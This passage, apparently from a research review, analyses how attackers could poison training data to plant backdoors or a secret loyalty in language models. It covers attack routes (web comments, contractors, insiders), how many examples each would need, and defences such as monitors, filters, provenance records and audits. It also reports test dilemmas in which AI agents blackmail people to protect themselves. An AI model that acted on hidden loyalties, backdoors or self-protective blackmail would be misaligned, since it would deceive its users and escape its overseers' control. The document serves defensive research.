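An attacker could supply the missing knowledge about Brindle by writing documents about the company. More generally, an attacker who has too few varied situations could put more information into each example. A document can state a rule, and a reasoning trace (the steps a model writes before its answer) can give the reason for an action, while an example that shows only the action leaves the model to infer both. In one poisoning experiment, stating a rule worked far better than demonstrating it, but the planted behaviour was a single fixed command. Most of the evidence on more complicated behaviour comes from developers' efforts to make models behave well.

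### Stating a rule instead of demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues compared demonstrations with statements by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining data. The demonstrations were sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with a fixed harmful command. The statements were ordinary technical prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. For the German backdoor, a demonstration would be a conversation with "copper umbrella" in the request and a reply in German, while a statement would be a page of documentation saying that requests containing "copper umbrella" are answered in German.

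The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model after all its later training, averaged over three runs. Pass@32, described earlier, counts a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 tries. Pass@1 is the share of individual tries in which the command appeared.

| Trigger | Stated, Pass@32 | Stated, Pass@1 | Demonstrated, Pass@32 | Demonstrated, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
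| Rare string in a passage added to the request | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string at a random place in the request | 12.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Pass@32 makes the attack look more effective than the per-try hit rate does, and it can also hide how unevenly the hits are spread across prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of a hit on each independent try, about 44% of prompts would produce at least one hit in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the hits must have clustered on a minority of prompts, where the command appeared in roughly one try in six. The rare-string results also varied a lot between runs, from 3.8% to 20.0% in the second row of the table. For the file-path trigger, stating the rule still clearly helps on either measure.

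Later training did little to remove the stated backdoor. With the file-path trigger, Pass@32 was 30.2% after pretraining, before the model had learned the chat format used in the tests. It rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and then barely changed. With the rare string, Pass@32 peaked at 13.8%, and reinforcement learning reduced it by about a quarter.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, which clean conversations can overwrite, whereas statements teach a belief that the model can act on in any format. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. The backdoor taught by demonstrations scored almost zero straight after pretraining, so later training had little visible behaviour to overwrite. The demonstrations also used different chat formats from the one in the tests, because an outside attacker would not know which format the developer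 will choose. The model may therefore have tied the command to the wrong formats. Demonstrations worked well for Pallakonda and colleagues, who poisoned the fine-tuning data directly.

Even when the poisoned documents stated the rule, the backdoor needed many of them. A poison fraction of 0.1% amounted to roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries per prompt, and with 250, no model produced it after fine-tuning. The 2,500 documents were short, and together contained about as many tokens as the 250 longer documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

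The experiment also can't show whether statements need less variety than demonstrations. Both kinds of document covered the same number of topics, and the statements came in 50 writing styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues never reduced the number of topics to see which kind failed first. They leave open whether a payload that the model has to adapt to each situation would last as well as a fixed command.

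### Describing a character or a set of rules

Some developers now train models on documents about how an AI should behave, usually between pretraining and fine-tuning. Like the attacker, they can't demonstrate the behaviour they want in every situation the model will meet.

Baines and colleagues found that descriptions helped, but not reliably. Documents about the Charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's obedience to two undemonstrated clauses from 19% to 53%. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, obedience rose only from 26% to 37%. By default, the documents also included examples of dispatchers applying those two clauses. When the researchers replaced these examples with an equal amount of plain description, the gain shrank in both models, so part of the original gain came from the examples rather than the descriptions.

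The same experiments show that a model can recite a rule without following it. The 164 conflicting decisions overrode GLM-4.5-Air's training on the Charter, though they contained fewer than 100,000 tokens and the Charter documents contained 190 million. Afterwards, the model still recited and endorsed the Charter in conversation about as readily as before. In another test, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about an invented version of Python, then fine-tuned them on examples that used only four of its eight special rules. During fine-tuning, the models used the other four rules less.

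OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a larger test. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave badly. They trained a third copy on neither set. They then gave all three copies reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and code.

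On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. In most chat tests, the copy trained on stories of bad behaviour did about as well as the one trained on stories of good behaviour, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, they did not reliably differ on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked mainly by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. An attacker who relied on descriptions of a loyal assistant might likewise make the model very familiar with loyalty without making it more loyal.

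Anthropic had better results with its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone to protect itself or its goal. They cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

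The later training is a likely reason for the different outcomes. In Anthropic's experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded the harmless behaviour that the documents described, while OpenAI's later training was unrelated to alignment. Later training would not reinforce a secret loyalty in this way, because no honest developer would reward it. Even when nothing opposes the documents, their effect is uncertain. According to Anthropic, the earlier study *Believe It or Not* found that training on such documents only sometimes implants genuine beliefs.

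### Kwon's case for poisoning the reasoning

Kwon also suggests that poisoned reasoning traces might reduce the amount of varied data an attacker needs. Developers increasingly train models on a context, a reasoning trace and an output, and the model learns to imitate the trace as well as the output. A poisoned trace could show the model how to get from a goal and a situation to an action. Traces from a few varied situations might then achieve what would otherwise take demonstrations from a great many.

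The number pairs from earlier show why this could work. The example f(3, 7) = 5 fits several rules equally well. If it also includes the working "3 + 2 = 5", only "add 2 to the first number" fits, so the trace rules out the others without an example from a new context.

In terms of the earlier calculation, a good reasoning trace would let each context rule out more rival explanations, so the attacker would need fewer contexts, though nobody has measured how many fewer.

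Kwon expects the attack to depend on imitation, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces, and an unpoisoned model would not reason its way to serving a hidden principal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the traces in the data, no matter how much they differ from its own.

Kwon also raises the rival possibility that the model learns only to write text that sounds like goal-directed reasoning, in contexts that resemble the training data. Kwon leaves the question open and expects the answer to depend on how capable the model is. Baines and colleagues observed something similar in Gemma 4 26B. After the model was trained on documents about the Charter and then with reinforcement learning on ambiguous decisions, it often used the Charter's ideas in its reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest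 crew anyway.

### Altered traces with correct answers

Two poisoning experiments changed the traces and left the questions and answers correct. Their results look very different.

In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 clean reasoning examples plus up to 210 poisoned ones. In each poisoned example, the reasoning trace began with one mathematics problem and switched to solving another. Together, the poisoned examples linked four problems in a chain, but no example contained more than one link. They tested whether the model would join the links, and whether it would answer the wrong question.

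With 60 poisoned examples, 10.25% of the model's reasoning traces on new test questions ended on the wrong problem, as did 3.25% of its answers. With 210, the figures were 63.75% and 14%. The model thus learned the diverted reasoning from relatively few examples, but this usually did not affect its answers. Even with 210 examples, it followed two links in a row in at most 3% of tests and never followed all three.

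Foerster and colleagues give two explanations: that reasoning lets a model notice that something is wrong and recover, and that the trace and the answer had become disconnected. The second seems to account for more of the result, because the model openly debated the mismatch in only 17 of 680 traces. More often, it returned to the original problem as soon as it began its answer.

The poisoned data probably encouraged this disconnection, because every poisoned example paired a diverted trace with a correct answer. When the researchers also changed the training answers for the last link in the chain, the model gave diverted answers to that problem 84% of the time. The rate stayed at about 14% for the two other links, where the training answers were still correct, so the change did not spread even to closely related problems. The model's answers followed the answers it had been trained on much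 more closely than its reasoning.

*Thought-Transfer* reports success rates above 70% on tasks absent from the training data, in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were advertisements, distorted explanations of concepts and security flaws in code. In one case, altered reasoning traces for organic chemistry problems changed the model's recommendations about online privacy.

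The gap may arise because a model can recommend a product and still answer the user's question properly, whereas answering a different mathematics problem contradicts what the model has learned is correct. A secret loyalty could resemble either case. If a shopper asks which soup to buy, the assistant can favour Brindle without saying anything false. If an inspector asks whether Brindle's factory passed its last test, the assistant may have to give an answer that contradicts the information it has.

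*Thought-Transfer* is the best evidence so far that poisoned traces can carry a behaviour from one kind of task to another. But the attacker chose the target task beforehand and altered the traces with that task in mind. Although online privacy was missing from the training tasks, the attacker had foreseen it. An attack counted as successful if the response contained the planted content, so the model did not have to work out for itself what would help anyone.

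### Teaching reasons in benign training

Another part of *Teaching Claude Why* gives the clearest sign that training on reasons can do more than training on actions. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different datasets and measured how often it still misbehaved.

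| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant handled dilemmas well had only a small effect, although the conversations closely resembled the tests. Adding discussion of the assistant's values to the replies had a much larger effect. To produce these replies, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions about values, then removed the instructions before training. The instructions may also have changed the replies in other ways, so the improvement may not come from the discussion of values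 alone.

The advice data worked with about 1/28 as many tokens as the largest set of dilemmas, even though it differed more from the tests. In these conversations the user faced the dilemma, and the assistant only discussed it, without using tools. The model trained on this data also behaved better in a broader automated audit. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution more closely, misbehaviour went back up to 19%. The training situations were essentially the same with and without this step, so the difference came from what the assistant wrote.

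This is close to the comparison that matters for poisoning, which keeps the contexts the same and changes the outputs. But the reasons were part of the visible reply, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning. The result shows that training on actions with explanations can teach a model more than training on actions alone, but it isn't direct evidence about training on reasoning traces.

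Variety still helped. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on simple chat conversations, then added versions with more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the assistant never needed. The model improved faster on the dilemmas with these versions included.

Lin and colleagues did use reasoning traces in their puzzle experiments, which separate the effect of traces from that of variety. A model trained on Sokoban with varied names for the moves could handle unfamiliar names but not harder puzzles. Training on worked reasoning instead of bare moves helped with the harder puzzles, including larger grids with more boxes. The models needed both traces and varied names to do well on both kinds of test. The traces came from a model that had already mastered the puzzles, and the researchers kept only those that led to correct answers, so the quality of the traces may explain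 part of the benefit.

For a secret loyalty, this suggests that reasoning traces could teach a model to work out what would help its principal without teaching it to think about the principal in unfamiliar kinds of tasks. The attacker might therefore need varied contexts as well as traces.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) took models trained to follow written principles and tested them in finance and medicine, two fields absent from their training. In 72% of finance comparisons and 86% of medical ones, judges preferred the answers of a trained 32-billion-parameter model to those of a version that relied on prompting. This doesn't show how training on demonstrations alone would have done.

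Training can also have broad effects without explanations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for behaving well in realistic scenarios instead of giving it text to imitate. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the trained domains.

### From good behaviour to a planted loyalty

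Before Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude, it already had years of writing about ethics in its pretraining data and a good deal of safety training, so their examples strengthened a character that was partly there. In the earlier calculation, this means the rival explanations start with little or no advantage. Reasoned examples of loyalty to a hidden principal would conflict with that safety training, so each one might have much less effect. A model whose training data includes many loyal and secretive characters might adopt one easily, as Dearnaley argued, but these experiments don't test that.

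An outside attacker also has no control over the rest of the training, and a developer could supply conflicting examples by accident. If the fine-tuning data included a few hundred honest product comparisons in which Brindle loses, they would count against "help Brindle" much as the 164 decisions counted against the Charter.

Descriptions seem more useful for teaching a model facts about a principal than for making it loyal to that principal. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught Claude the contents of its constitution better than conversations did, but the advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about its values. An attacker might therefore combine documents about Brindle with a smaller set of reasoned examples. The documents would also have to convey when the assistant should hold back, but Baines and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn the wrong thing from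 documents that contain negations.

Nobody has published a direct test of Kwon's proposal. Such a test would involve planting the same loyalty with and without reasoning traces, in the same number of contexts, and comparing the results on unfamiliar kinds of task. The benign results are a poor substitute. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how trained behaviour spreads, and still predict it using rules of thumb from earlier experiments.

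## What the data requirement means for attackers and defenders

A secret loyalty that works in unforeseen situations might need tens of thousands of varied examples. If so, an attacker would have to write them, get them into the training data, and keep the developer from noticing them. Language models have made the writing easy. The difficulty of the other two steps depends on what access the attacker has and how closely the developer checks its data.

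### Writing the examples

Language models wrote all 60,237 conversations in Lamerton and Roger's loyalty experiment, and an attacker could generate ten times as many with little extra effort. In terms of N = C × S, this makes a large N easy to reach, but not necessarily a large C, because the conversations cover only the situations that a person or model comes up with. A language model asked for conversations in which an assistant favours Brindle will probably write about recipes, shopping and restaurant menus, and may never write about a warehouse stock list unless the request mentions warehouses.

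The attacker could also ask a model to list places where an assistant might deal with soup, and the list would probably include some that the attacker had missed. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because neither the attacker nor the model can predict what the developer will build in two years.

The attacker also has to find out whether the examples work. They can train an open model on the examples and test it, but the target model may respond differently to the same data. The three models in the study by Beniwal and colleagues responded differently from one another.

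### Posting on the web

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text from public comment sections would reach a training set. The researchers replaced the comments in saved copies of web pages with their own text, rather than posting on real websites, then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

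They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Converting the pages to plain text preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Multiplying these gives the share of attempts that would succeed:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set would have to target about 186,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Lamerton and Roger used roughly 39,000 conversations to demonstrate the loyalty they studied, and getting that many into the training set would take about 29 million pages.

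Both figures probably make the attack look easier than it is. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, so 250 comments might not plant even a simple backdoor. A long conversation that demonstrates a loyalty would not fit in a typical comment. Real websites may also block automated posts, and commercial developers may filter their data differently.

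Poisoned comments that reach the training set may not have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They tested whether each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The table shows how far the poison shifted this preference, in percentage points, when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

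| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models kept less of the preference after ordinary fine-tuning, although the largest had trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest. Adding more poisoned text didn't help much either, since the largest model's preference still shifted by 2.3 points after fine-tuning when it had trained on a hundredth as much. Differences this small are uncertain because the test used only 20 held-out statements for each of three pairs of companies.

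Some planted behaviours, such as the command backdoors that Hu and colleagues created by stating a rule, last longer. A mild preference may be easier to overwrite because it affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes directly. A loyalty that affects answers in many ordinary situations might be exposed to later training in the same way.

Web poisoning has already worked at least once for a narrow purpose. According to *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and this text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. According to the same report, web poisoning is unlikely to be able to plant a sophisticated loyalty, because that may require more precise changes than an indirect method allows.

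### Contractors and insiders

A contractor who writes fine-tuning data has a more direct route into the training set. The developer commissioned the examples and will probably use most of them. The contractor may also know the format and the kinds of task. But a contractor hired to write medical conversations can't easily add warehouse orders, so the job may limit the variety of contexts.

An attacker who can edit a shared supplier's training data could affect several companies' models. Mercor, for example, supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). After the breach at Mercor, The Next Web (2026) pointed out the risk of rival companies depending on the same supplier. The reported harm was a data leak, not poisoning.

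Insiders have the most freedom. *AI Integrity* says they can study the developer's filters and write examples that will pass them, and that fine-tuning data is likely to receive less scrutiny than web text. Companies already worry about what employees can access. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that in October 2026 an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI led researchers to call for tighter controls on access to sensitive information.

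An insider with enough access may not need to poison the data. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that the easiest attack, if the company doesn't prevent it, is probably to replace a widely used model with a version openly trained or instructed to be loyal to the attacker. The attacker would still have to make that version loyal, but could use as much data as they liked.

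Developers' growing use of synthetic data gives attackers another way around the data requirement. If the model that generates the data is already loyal to the attacker, the developer's own requests will supply the varied contexts. *AI Integrity* warns that compromised models could pass loyalties to their successors this way. The attacker would still have had to plant a loyalty in the first model broad enough to show up in those contexts.

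Needing a lot of varied data therefore hinders outsiders much more than insiders. This is only partly reassuring, because *AI Integrity* describes states as the most likely attackers, and states can obtain an insider's access.

### The chance of catching one example

More poisoned examples give the developer more chances to find one. If a checker has a probability q of catching each example, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one out of N is

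1 − (1 − q)^N

Each example escapes with probability 1 − q, so all N escape with probability (1 − q)^N. The table uses three values of N from earlier experiments: the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, the 896 training examples after which the fixed-trigger backdoor worked every time, and the roughly 48,000 exposures in the diluted loyalty runs.

| Poisoned examples (N) | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
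|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2% | 22% | 92% |
| 896 | 9% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 48,000 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Some of the 48,000 exposures were repeats, and a checker who sees the same conversation twice doesn't get two independent chances to catch it. However, detection would still be almost certain with 39,000 distinct demonstrations at q = 0.1%. To keep the risk as low as it is with 250 documents, the attacker would have to make each demonstration about 156 times harder to catch.

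The calculation depends heavily on each example having an independent chance of being caught. Examples from one attacker often share a style and a purpose, so a checker that misses one may miss them all. If there is a 50% chance that the checker can't recognise this kind of poison at all, the chance of detection can't exceed 50%, however many examples there are.

Each additional context gives the checker another chance to detect the poisoning. Suppose the checker has a 1% chance of noticing something wrong in any given context, and more examples from the same context don't help. It would then detect the poisoning about 10% of the time if a thousand examples covered ten contexts, and almost always if they covered a thousand. But repetition can also expose the poisoning, because a checker that compares examples with one another might notice a hundred soup recipes that all praise Brindle. Varied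 examples would be harder to find that way.

### False alarms

Flagging a poisoned example helps only if someone recognises it as poison. Suppose a checker scans a million conversations and flags half of the poisoned ones and 1% of the clean ones. If 250 are poisoned, it flags 125 of them along with about 10,000 clean ones, so only about 1% of the flagged conversations are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 50 flagged conversations may find no poisoned ones. If 39,000 are poisoned, about two thirds of the flagged conversations are poisoned, and the reviewer would see the pattern almost immediately. A large attack is therefore more likely to be flagged and easier to recognise.

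Lamerton and Roger tried this kind of monitoring on a small scale. They took 100 random conversations from each of their three diluted datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

| Poison fraction | Conversations with the top rating | Poisoned ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts alone are too small to establish that the share fell, because one out of three is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 79%. We should still expect a fall, because the monitor gave two clean conversations the top rating in every sample while the amount of poison shrank.

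The table also doesn't show how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. At these poison fractions, the three samples together should have contained about 22, so the monitor probably gave the top rating to around 40% of them, along with about 2% of the clean conversations. If those rates held at a poison fraction of 0.1%, only about one top-rated conversation in 50 would be poisoned.

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and they see monitoring as a primary line of defence. But their poisoned data was unusually easy to recognise because it showed an assistant encouraging political violence and other extreme acts. A conversation where an assistant recommends Brindle's soup would probably get the lowest rating from a monitor. To find it, the monitor would have to look for an unexplained preference across many conversations instead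 of judging each one separately.

Even a large amount of poisoned data may also be hard to spot. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) and *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) both report that some traits can pass to a model through data that looks innocuous. Nature Asia notes that the traits in the first study were simple, such as a favourite animal, so it remains unclear whether a complex loyalty could spread this way. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective, so testing suspicious data separately can mislead defenders.

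### Filters and records of where data came from

*AI Integrity* shows why filtering alone is unlikely to stop a small attack. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter removes 99% of poison, the attacker has to supply 25,000. If it removes 99.9%, they need 250,000, which would still make up only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens that a very large model might train on. For a loyalty that required 39,000 examples, the attacker would have to supply 39 million to get enough past the stronger filter.

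The calculation assumes that the filter never removes clean text. Real filters do, and one that wrongly removed 1% would discard a trillion tokens from a dataset of that size. *AI Integrity* predicts that this loss would make the resulting models less capable.

An attacker who supplies 250,000 documents to get 250 through the filters also leaves 249,750 in the rejected text, where someone might find them. But a developer would need some reason to look there, because the amount of rejected text is enormous. In the study by Graf and colleagues, the filters rejected about 93% of pages with ordinary comments.

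Provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from, could provide that reason. *AI Integrity* recommends recording each web page's address and collection time, and which model wrote each synthetic example. Outside suppliers would provide a record of everyone who had handled their data. The developer would also keep the data in tamper-resistant storage, log every change, and require more than one person to approve changes.

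If a developer keeps records of where each training example came from, finding one poisoned example lets them examine everything else from the same source. If a whole batch got past a checker because its examples were similar, that similarity would also make the rest easier to find once one was known. An attacker could spread the examples over many sources to avoid this, but that takes more effort, especially for someone who depends on one supplier or one employee.

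Graf and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to web text. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post, filter comments separately from the main text, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. Website owners could require logins and limit how often people can post.

### Checking the finished model

A developer can also test a model after training. Testers have more chances to detect a broad loyalty than a narrow backdoor, just as data checkers have more chances to catch an attack that uses more poisoned examples. If a loyal model noticeably favoured Brindle in one ordinary test out of 1,000, 3,000 independent tests would have about a 95% chance of revealing the loyalty. The same tests might never trigger a backdoor that requires a secret password. A loyalty that acts only when it is unlikely to be noticed would be harder to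 detect than the broad loyalty but easier than the password backdoor.

Lamerton and Roger's results show that even a fairly narrow loyalty can be hard to detect. They gave auditors different amounts of information and tried five fixed methods of getting the models to reveal their loyalty, such as asking directly or starting the answer for them. None worked when the auditor didn't know the principal, even if the auditor knew what kind of user activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the principal, no method succeeded in more than 5 of 30 attempts on any model.

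An auditor could test many possible principals and conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing 100 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would require running and assessing 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most likely candidates.

Forethought was more optimistic in January 2026. It thought tests of a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty at the time, but expected this to change as models became better at keeping secrets. Lamerton and Roger's later results show that passing such tests isn't good evidence against a narrow loyalty. They don't directly contradict Forethought's view, because their models acted only for particular users, whereas the loyalty that most worries Forethought is active all the time.

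*AI Integrity* therefore recommends also examining the model's parameters and internal activity, which can reveal some backdoors that behavioural tests miss. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining data checks with provenance records and audits of the trained model. A hidden behaviour may escape all of these checks, so *AI Integrity* also recommends monitoring and restricting the model while it is in use. An assistant that orders warehouse stock, for instance, could have a spending limit and a second model checking its orders.

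### Which protections to build first

Forethought describes three levels of protection. In Plan A, a company prevents anyone from secretly replacing a model, audits the models it trains, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B leaves out the record. In Plan C, the company only audits its models. Forethought suspected that leading companies were at this level when it wrote the note.

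A large data requirement helps the defender most under Plan A. If an attacker can add data without leaving a record, the company can't count on those examples to reveal the attack, however many there are. If the attacker can replace the whole model, it hardly matters how much poisoned data the backdoor needs.

Forethought considers Plan A the best long-term solution, but would devote about 55% of research to Plan B and 40% to Plan A in case very capable AI arrives before companies have built the necessary systems. It proposes contests in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to detect the attack, each improving its methods in response to the other. *AI Integrity* recommends that the US government organize similar exercises, along with voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing information about attacks, and new research programmes.

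These measures have drawbacks. Approvals and record-keeping slow researchers down, and saving a model's full state at every training step would take an enormous amount of storage. *AI Integrity* also suggests keeping the details of data filters from most staff so that an insider can't learn to evade them, but acknowledges that this could make the filters worse and give a few people a great deal of control. Forethought thinks early research could show which measures are worthwhile, which matters because companies may need to start building data-tracking systems well before the most serious attacks become possible.
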